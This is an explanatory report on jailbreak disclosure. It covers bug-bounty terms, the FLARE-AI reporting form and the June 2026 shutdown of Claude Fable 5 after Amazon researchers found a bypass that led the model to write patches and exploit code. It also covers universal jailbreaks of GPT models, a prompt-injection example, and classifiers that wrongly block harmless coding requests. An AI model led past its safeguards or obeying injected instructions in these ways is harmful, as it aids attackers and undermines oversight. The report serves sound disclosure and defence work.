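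Anthropic gives people who find ordinary security bugs more freedom to tell other companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, it asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation, and says it will never try to restrict reports about other companies' services. The May 2026 bounty policy repeats that promise but drops the request, and it tells finders not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party until Anthropic gives written permission. The promise and the secrecy rule are compatible if a finder tells another company about the flaw in that company's product without mentioning Anthropic. Extending the promise to the weapons bounties would remove much of the ambiguity in their terms.

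The companies grade submissions themselves, often by criteria that participants cannot see. The secrecy terms also prevent a participant who disagrees with a rejection from publishing the jailbreak and letting others judge it, as the finder of a software bug could. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend publishing the grading criteria and letting an independent expert hear appeals. Any decision to overrule the expert would need senior managers' approval.

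Non-disclosure agreements have also spread through ordinary bug bounties. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them", especially without guaranteed payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's April bounty, though forum comments cannot show how many skilled testers stay away. One user who worked in the area thought the agreement was too much to ask.

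The proposed compromise would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let participants describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Participants could also notify governments and other affected developers immediately. This would preserve most of the protection against misuse, since an attacker learns little from the news that a jailbreak exists. A general description might still help a skilled attacker find the method, so a company would still need to review what participants planned to publish.

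### Do jailbreaks suit bounties?

Google argues against paying for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. OpenAI gave a related reason in 2023, saying that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

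The tests of Grok 4.5 support parts of both arguments, since the model resisted Barton-Cooper's jailbreak but not most of the combinations that FAR.AI's tester chose. Those combinations show why bounties are hard to price. Anthropic's security bounty pays once when several vulnerabilities share an underlying cause, and engineers can usually tell whether they do by looking at the code. FAR.AI built all its combinations from 67 simple techniques. A company that paid $1,000 for each of the 385 combinations that worked would have owed $385,000 for what may have been a handful of weaknesses. Offering the main prize only for the first universal jailbreak, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem.

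Google's argument is therefore a good reason not to pay a fixed sum for every jailbreak, but a weaker reason not to offer a channel where researchers can describe a method and get a reply. Google's in-product tools do not provide such a channel.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part. Legal scholars have warned that a company may avoid recording its models' risks because a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". On this view, ignoring a report is legally safer for the company than acknowledging it and failing to act. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in support of a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support. This does not establish that any company ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons, since understaffing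 would also leave reports unanswered.

Refusing reports also carries risks. Anthropic has argued that without a legitimate and well-paid channel, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Other researchers may publish it out of frustration or to force a quick fix.

### The cost of reading reports

Any channel that accepts reports from the public attracts bad ones, and AI has made these much easier to write. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with each submission to its security bounty. It may close false or purely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable". Researchers may still use AI to look for bugs, but they have to check the results before submitting them.

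A rule like this can save a lot of work. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are genuine, and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take 500 hours. If requiring a demonstration removes 90% of the false reports and 10% of the genuine ones, 140 remain, which take 70 hours to check. The company loses five real findings, perhaps from people who noticed a problem but lacked the skill to demonstrate it.

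A developer can receive many valid reports of flaws that share a cause. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic said it had received reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding assistant, and was working on a general fix. It would still accept new reports but would probably close any that the fix would cover as duplicates. A developer with an open jailbreak channel would face the same problem on a larger scale.

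OpenAI encourages better reports through its November bonuses for reliable demonstrations. The company's engineers also use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, Pogorelec reports. Google has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software, according to SecurityWeek. An overload of reports may be the cause, but the pause alone is weak evidence of that.

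Companies can automate only part of the triage for jailbreak reports. A program can send a reported prompt 100 times and count how often the model complies, which would settle most questions about reproducibility. Judging whether the answers would help someone build a weapon is harder. A company that relied on an automated grader like FAR.AI's, which missed many successful jailbreaks, would reject many valid reports. Having specialists read every answer would be more accurate but slow and expensive, especially for a public channel, which could receive far more submissions than a bounty with a few hundred invited participants.

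## June 2026: one form that can reach many recipients

A researcher who found a flaw in the models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early 2026 had to work out what each company accepted and fill in a separate form for each. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling. On 1 July 2026 they released a demonstration of FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), open-source software that turns one submission into a report for many recipients. It grew out of the standard report that several of the same researchers proposed in March 2025.

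### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Developers run four of them: one at Anthropic, one at Google and two at OpenAI. CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE run three more. The others are Mozilla's 0DIN, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (a public repository of AI incidents and controversies) and a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Some governments use the OECD framework internally, but it has no public form.

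| System | Required fields | All fields | Accepts anonymous reports | Has a process for sharing or coordinating | Has a route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
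| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes | No |

A form with more fields doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. Longpre and colleagues listed 29 kinds that a report might contain, such as steps for reproducing the flaw. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form covers 11 of them with seven fields, presumably because one field can request several things, while 0DIN's form covers nine with ten fields. MITRE's form covers 19 with 53 fields, and the OECD's covers 21 with 29 fields.

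Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. These counts reflect stated policies more than practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the eight, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The team looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some details may be out of date. For example, the Anthropic form appears to belong to the unpaid programme that the company closed in May.

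Longpre and colleagues identified five problems from the survey and their conversations with researchers. Reporting channels are hard to find, and it is often unclear what they accept. Many forms leave out details that analysts need, and recipients seldom pass reports on. Few systems explain what to do about material that is illegal even to possess.

Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know which reporting channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of CERT/CC or MITRE. Those who find a channel can still misjudge its scope. For example, Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three in its bounty. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finder has gone public or is about to.

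Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for AI companies' disclosure policies on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found that 96 companies in their sample had no means of reporting a vulnerability. FLARE-AI can save a finder the search, but a report to one of these companies would have no obvious destination.

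### Short forms or detailed reports

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, and nine worked for developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rest came from bodies such as CERT/CC, the incident databases, the bounty platforms and Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Security researchers also tested early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found.

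These researchers warned that a long list of required fields would discourage people from reporting. Developers wanted more detail so that they could reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team. Several asked for a way to identify the exact chat session, and some wanted to know the reporter's country because of their obligations under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

Longpre and colleagues designed the form with a few required fields and many optional ones, which appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. The form highlights useful optional fields.

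The AI Incident Database gives some reason to doubt that people will fill these in. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that nearly all the database's records had basic fields, such as title and date, but few had the optional classifications by type of harm or cause. The comparison is imperfect because annotators can add those classifications later, whereas FLARE-AI relies on the person who found the flaw, who may still have the evidence open.

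The consultation also changed the form. The heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters people might do little harm to any one user but a great deal to society as a whole, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and society. Testers wanted to be able to answer "unknown" when they did not know which model a product used, and the team added that option.

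Longpre and colleagues consulted seven developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. They did not consult SpaceXAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, although each had a model among the easiest to jailbreak in the tests by Barton-Cooper or FAR.AI. They acknowledge that they spoke mainly to North American and European organisations. The form may therefore suit companies that already had reporting channels better than it suits those that most need one.

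### From three questions to a full report

The form has eight steps and opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which of four kinds of report the finder will write.

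| | No obvious use to someone with bad intent | Useful to someone with bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm yet** | Hazard report: nurses copy a chatbot's drug doses into patients' charts without checking them | Vulnerability report: an email assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's message |
| **Harm has occurred** | Real-world incident report: a patient takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice and falls ill | Security incident report: a stranger has used the flaw to steal private mail |

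Finders do not have to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability, and the form accepts all four kinds of report. This helps people report other flaws to companies whose channels are limited to vulnerabilities, though those companies may still reject the reports. The question about bad intent is hard to answer because someone could misuse almost any flaw. A jailbreak for weapons information clearly qualifies, but two people who noticed the same faulty drug advice might answer differently and produce different kinds of report.

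In the next step, the finder selects the affected system and can add contact details. Selecting a system displays the developer's usage policies, so the finder can look for a rule that the model's behaviour breaks. The finder chooses the type of impact before writing a description. Choosing "psychological", for example, opens narrower options such as harassment.

The six required items are an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the flaw's impact and the time. Optional fields include steps for reproducing the flaw, statistical evidence, supporting files and publication plans. A finder sees between 17 and 30 fields in all, depending on the answers.

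FLARE-AI handles child sexual abuse material separately because possessing it can be a crime whatever the holder's motive. A researcher who attached an image as evidence could break the law, and so could a company that received it. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept these reports and directs people to the proper authorities. On the advice of child-safety experts, the team made the warning appear for several categories of harm, including harm to children in general, because a reporter might not file such a case under "sexualisation".

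Some of the experts had suggested a compromise in which the full evidence would go to a specialist body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and FLARE-AI would take a separate report naming the model and the risk without sensitive material. The paper instead describes a system that blocks these reports entirely. That protects finders and recipients, but the developer does not learn through FLARE-AI that its model has the flaw.

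### Categories that recipients already use

A report that goes to many organisations needs categories they can recognise, so Longpre and colleagues took theirs from existing lists. The harm categories come from AIAAIC and cover physical, psychological, economic, environmental and reputational harm. The flaw categories draw on the Top 10 lists of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software.

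The form includes fields for possible causes that are compatible with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to software bugs. CWE complements the CVE list, which covers individual bugs. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also informed the design. It describes how attackers target AI systems, for example by tampering with a model's training data, and is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods.

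FLARE-AI can also convert its reports to fit AVID. AVID sorts AI failures under security, ethics and performance, and by the stage of development at which they arise. In one AVID entry, a model that rates the sentiment of text gave the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" different ratings depending on the country. AVID files this under ethics, as a form of bias, and assigns it to the deployment stage.

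AVID is small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. It has since added entries, including the jailbreak reported in February 2026 that affected at least six companies' models. AVID has also rebuilt its database for general-purpose AI and agents, replacing its single classification with several and adding tools that import findings from automated scanners. Anyone who maintains a converter like FLARE-AI's will have to update it as AVID makes such changes.

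Converting a report from one set of categories to another can also make it harder to find. Suppose the invented chatbot Fern answers Welsh speakers in English. In AVID, one person might file this under ethics, as unequal treatment of a group, and another under performance, as poor accuracy. OWASP's list is mainly about security and has no obvious place for it. An analyst who searched only under one heading would miss reports filed under the other.

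### A report that software can sort

FLARE-AI produces the finished report as a JSON file, a plain-text format that pairs each field's name with its value. It also offers a JSON-LD version, which adds links that explain what the fields mean and connect them to other records. A recipient's software can use these links to recognise that two reports from different people concern the same model. The JSON-LD file also contains a copy of the plain report for recipients whose software cannot read the links.

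The paper's sample file describes the attack by Carlini and colleagues that extracted part of OpenAI's models. It rates the severity as high and lists the affected system, the steps to reproduce the attack and a plan to publish within 30 days. It also marks the flaw as having caused real-world harm. Carlini's team had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data, so most analysts would probably call this a vulnerability that nobody had yet exploited. If the sample were a real report, a program counting incidents would wrongly include it.

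The sample names only an OpenAI model, although Google also had to change its API after the attack. FLARE-AI automatically adds developers only for models the finder tags. Carlini's team knew which other services to warn, but someone with less experience might test and tag one chatbot without informing its competitors.

### Choosing who receives it

A finder can download the file and keep it private, or send it to organisations they choose. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which avoids the risk of theft from a central store. The finder can also select recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, with the most relevant already ticked. FLARE-AI then sends the report by official email or directly to the recipient's software.

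The design sends developers the full technical details but sends incident databases only what is fit for publication. It also lets recipients retrieve reports and send progress updates to the finder. This would require someone to keep records, which may be hard to combine with the default of storing nothing.

Most of this routing did not work yet at launch. For all but the few organisations that had agreed to receive reports, the demonstration produced only the file and a list of suitable recipients, and the finder had to send the report.

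One planned route sends reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review each report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with firms that have built the model into their products. They can also issue a CVE number and a public note.

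Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the university's AI security response team and co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper, pointed out that someone who finds a problem in one model does not usually check whether other vendors' models share it. CERT/CC's analysts could check, and so catch some of the models the finder failed to tag. But they cannot make a vendor respond. When CERT/CC warned seven companies of two jailbreaks in 2025, it published a statement from only one.

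### How much work it saves

Someone who reports a security flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC separately has to fill in 30 or 31 required fields, by the survey's counts. Anthropic's form has five, Google's eight or nine, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form four and CERT/CC's 13. FLARE-AI's form has six required fields.

How much work the shared form saves depends on the number of recipients. Someone reporting a flaw in a single OpenAI product would have less to fill in on OpenAI's own form than on the shared one. CERT/CC also accounts for 13 of the 30 or 31 fields, and a six-field report would not contain everything it normally requires. Its staff would have to do without the missing information or ask the finder for it. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up.

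Comparing complete reports might be fairer. Filling in every field on all four forms would take 49 to 68 entries, against at most 30 in FLARE-AI. That is still a large reduction, and the finder describes the flaw once instead of four times. A single description also avoids small differences between versions, which could lead two companies to think they have separate problems.

The example would not work as well for a jailbreak. All three companies exclude jailbreaks from the bounties whose forms are in the calculation, so a jailbreak report would have to go through a different channel at each company. FLARE-AI can help by keeping the right addresses, and its website lists 15 reporting systems with notes on when to use each. Whether anyone acts on the report still depends on the company's policy.

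### Costs for the recipients

Making it easier to send a report to many organisations also makes it easier to waste their time. If a false report takes half an hour to check, sending it to 12 recipients wastes six hours in total, however little effort it took to write. Security researchers told the team that the system could fill with near-copies of one report, each with a slightly different prompt. They suggested software that compares reports by meaning, since a search for identical text would miss most of the copies.

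Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, raised a similar concern in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). She thought FLARE-AI could be useful to many developers but warned that such schemes may face a flood of minor reports and need the backing of credible organisations. Finding credible backing may be easier than handling the minor reports, since CERT/CC already has the necessary standing.

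Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it before a fix, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent with three recipients and 22 per cent with twelve. For a transferable jailbreak, a leak from the least careful company would expose all the others. A finder can reduce the risk by sending the details only to companies whose models are affected, or by letting CERT/CC decide whom to tell.

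Longpre and colleagues also warn that machine-readable reports may favour large companies, which can afford to connect their systems. A small developer would probably receive the same information by email and sort it by hand.

### Use since the launch

Neither the FLARE-AI team nor its partners appear to have published figures on use since July 2026, such as how many reports the system has delivered or how many flaws developers have fixed as a result. Before the launch, sessions with security researchers tested whether people could complete the form. The team corrected the confusing terms and missing options found in these sessions, but the sessions could not show whether the form leads more people to report flaws or helps companies fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research.

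The number of companies that take part will matter more than the design of the form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI a concrete first step towards an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports, but noted in August that it was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to engage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not commit them to answering the reports that arrive through the form.

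Legislation might encourage more of them to join. In June, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group were consulted on the bill, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards for flaw reporting and keep a central database. FLARE-AI's lead developers told him the bill would give companies a reason to deal with flaws in their systems. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the sponsors, describes a voluntary programme for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, so a company that ignored reports from outsiders could also choose not to take part.

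## June 2026: a jailbreak report takes Claude Fable 5 offline

FLARE-AI's demonstration came out on 1 July 2026, the day Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 after about 18 days offline. The US government had restricted the model because of a jailbreak report, which executives had passed to officials by phone. Those involved had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore mattered more than a jailbreak of a weaker model would have.

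Officials already distrusted Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

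### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, after the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had reviewed Fable 5. Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way to get information about software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem, but Kahn (2026) had earlier written in Fortune that it was unclear when the two companies first discussed it. Anthropic had reviewed a report of the bypass by the evening of 12 June, so it had at most three days' private notice.

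On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials on another subject. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy mentioned the bypass and the officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told him that day and added that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models were a concern. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) instead cites a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, could not establish whether the government had also asked for the tests. If it had, Amazon would naturally have reported to the government, whereas an independent finder would usually give the maker time to respond first.

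Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that five other companies had also found a workaround. Independent discoveries would suggest that the bypass was easy to find, but calls about Amazon's discovery would add little evidence of that. Neither outlet names the five, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

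Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June. A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials, argued that the bypass was narrow, and asked for more time and information. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on both models. The controls barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off all users by about 10 pm.

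Officials and Anthropic disagree about much of what they told each other. The versions below come mostly from people who spoke anonymously to Politico, Fox Business and Axios for *They screwed us* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, also claimed publicly that Amodei refused to act. Tom's Hardware quotes his post in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Albergotti (2026) reports the suspicion about China in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

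| Point in dispute | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
| Notice on 12 June | Officials spent hours begging the company to work with them | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and never asked for cooperation |
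| Evidence | The NSA had checked Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had proof | Officials gave no details of the threat in the first call |
| Willingness to act | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| China | A China-linked group may have gained access to Mythos | The White House did not raise this when discussing the jailbreak |

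Some of these versions are compatible. Anthropic could have had Amazon's report and still not known whether it was what alarmed the government. Amodei could have declined to take the model down without refusing to repair it. But the accounts of Friday's calls conflict directly, and neither side appears to have published a record of the calls.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. The Commerce Department planned to meet three of them on Monday, including Nicholas Carlini, whose team had told OpenAI and Google in 2024 about an attack that could steal part of their models. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous. The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls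 on both models on 30 June.

### What the bypass unlocked

Amazon's report is not public. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer who runs the consultancy Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Moussouris, who appears to be the only outside expert to have read it, described its contents in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

The researchers used open-source code with known bugs and new code with bugs they had planted. Fable 5 at first refused to help. The bypass got it to write patches, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the patches, working by hand in several steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a bug. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the model's ability to write such code was the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber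 defenders*). Security teams also write such code to understand bugs and check repairs.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same bugs. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Kimi is a Chinese model, so US export controls could not have kept it from attackers.

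These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence of what the bypass makes possible. A bug that every model can exploit is too easy to show what the strongest model could do once past its safeguards. Testing that would mean trying the bypass on bugs that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account does not describe such a test.

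Anthropic also explained why Fable 5 had refused work that other models do freely. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic considered Amazon's bypass a minor jailbreak because it unblocked only requests within that margin. A more serious jailbreak would unblock one specific harmful behaviour, and the most serious would be universal. A wider margin probably makes minor jailbreaks more common because there is more harmless work to unblock.

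Moussouris argued more broadly that software maintainers need a model that can find bugs, repair them and check the repairs, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. On this view, the behaviour in Amazon's report was "not a guardrail bypass". However, Moussouris also said, in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers had been trying to get past Fable 5's guardrails to make the underlying Mythos model find vulnerabilities, and that their test scripts could become proof-of-concept code.

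By the usual definition Amazon had found a jailbreak, and the useful disagreement was about how much it mattered.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Most had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence of what other models can do but little evidence of how far this bypass could go.

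### Why officials were alarmed

Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave users access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious.

Anthropic's own warnings supported part of this reasoning. In April it had limited the first release of Mythos, saying the model could wreak havoc in the wrong hands. A senior White House official told Politico that colleagues had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when Amodei would not take the model down over a known security problem.

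One official also told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats, since they had not passed the bar that Mythos set. This explains much of the deadlock, because Anthropic was judging the bypass by what it had produced so far, while officials were judging it by what the model could do if the bypass went further. The report was only a day or two old, so nobody could confidently rule that out. A short withdrawal would have been a defensible precaution, because the developer of a hosted model can switch it back on.

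There is little public evidence, however, that the bypass opened Mythos's full abilities. The government has not published the NSA's assessment, and Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The suspicion about China would have been a separate and perhaps stronger reason to act, but Nolan notes that Semafor, which reported it, could not tell what evidence the government had.

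### The repair and the promises

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although similar techniques may still work, as they did on Grok 4.5. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic says the answers to the few requests that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

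The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small error rate can produce many. As an invented example, if 100 of every million coding requests used the technique, and the classifier caught 99 of them while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest, it would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop those 99.

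In June Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this had happened, and that organisations unable to qualify for Mythos would suffer most. Anthropic did find a way to block the technique, but it apparently weakened the model for defenders, as Moussouris had expected.

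When it restored the model, Anthropic said that, besides opening the HackerOne channel, it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

Anthropic also promised to quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, tell the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards with them for testing. It would give officials earlier access to powerful new models and join a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June had created. These commitments are voluntary and don't define "quickly" in hours. If they had been in force on 11 June, officials might have heard about the bypass from Anthropic's engineers, along with an assessment, instead of from an investor's chief executive.

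### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI gave a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group at the US government's request, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI published the model's full system card on 9 July.

According to the security company Penligent's summary of the card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI put protections in place against those the institute reported. It says it reproduced each reported jailbreak, mitigated it and tested again. It also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one Nvidia A100 chip running for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

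OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 broadly. Forkast, a news site, called the government's treatment of the two models asymmetrical, since GPT-5.6's jailbreaks were potentially more severe than Fable 5's. They were more severe by Anthropic's ranking, which puts universal jailbreaks like GPT-5.6's in the worst category and Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak in the mildest. Severity alone therefore doesn't explain why the government treated Fable 5 more strictly.

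But the institute was testing GPT-5.6 before its release, so OpenAI could respond before the public had the model, whereas Amazon found its bypass in a product already on sale. The government had also shaped GPT-5.6's release from the start, and OpenAI argued that the model was better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI's fixes may still have been incomplete, given the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention.

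GPT-5.5 is harder to reconcile with the officials' reasoning. The UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at attacking systems in the same tests, which weakens the official's claim that no other model had reached that level. Mythos 5 may be stronger than the version of Mythos in that comparison.

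### Reporting to a government without a measure of severity

This is a single case with unusual causes, so it cannot establish how governments usually respond to jailbreak reports. The NSA reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon had tested anything, and Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration for months. If the same report had been about a company on better terms with the White House, the government might have quietly asked the company to fix the flaw.

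The case shows how quickly a report can skip the normal stages of disclosure. Officials made the decisive judgement of severity in about a day, while Anthropic was still disputing the finding. Anthropic had a classifier ready within three weeks, so an ordinary software embargo might have given it enough time, though it was working under extreme pressure and with the government's help. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, three weeks would have been far too long to leave the model running.

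A shared measure of severity would have helped the two sides choose between those courses, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would not have settled the argument by itself, because any sensible scale would depend on how many kinds of attack the bypass unlocked, and Amazon's report covered only a few examples. But it would have shown both sides that they still needed to test whether the technique worked on harder targets.

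The shutdown could also make companies less willing to look for flaws or to tell anyone about them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government. Companies that find flaws in another developer's model also have reason to hesitate. Herrera and Nolan quote an Amazon engineer who said colleagues joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, in which Amazon holds a large stake. These are predictions so far, and OpenAI still published the UK institute's findings about GPT-5.6 less than four weeks after Fable 5 went offline.

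## July to November 2026: scoring how severe a jailbreak is

In June 2026 Anthropic and US officials disagreed about whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious enough to take the model offline. When Anthropic restored the model, it argued that developers had no agreed standard for choosing which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. A severity score would give both the same scale. A triage team with 40 open reports could start with the highest-scoring ones, and an official might understand what a company meant by calling a jailbreak "level 1".

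### How CVSS scores a software bug

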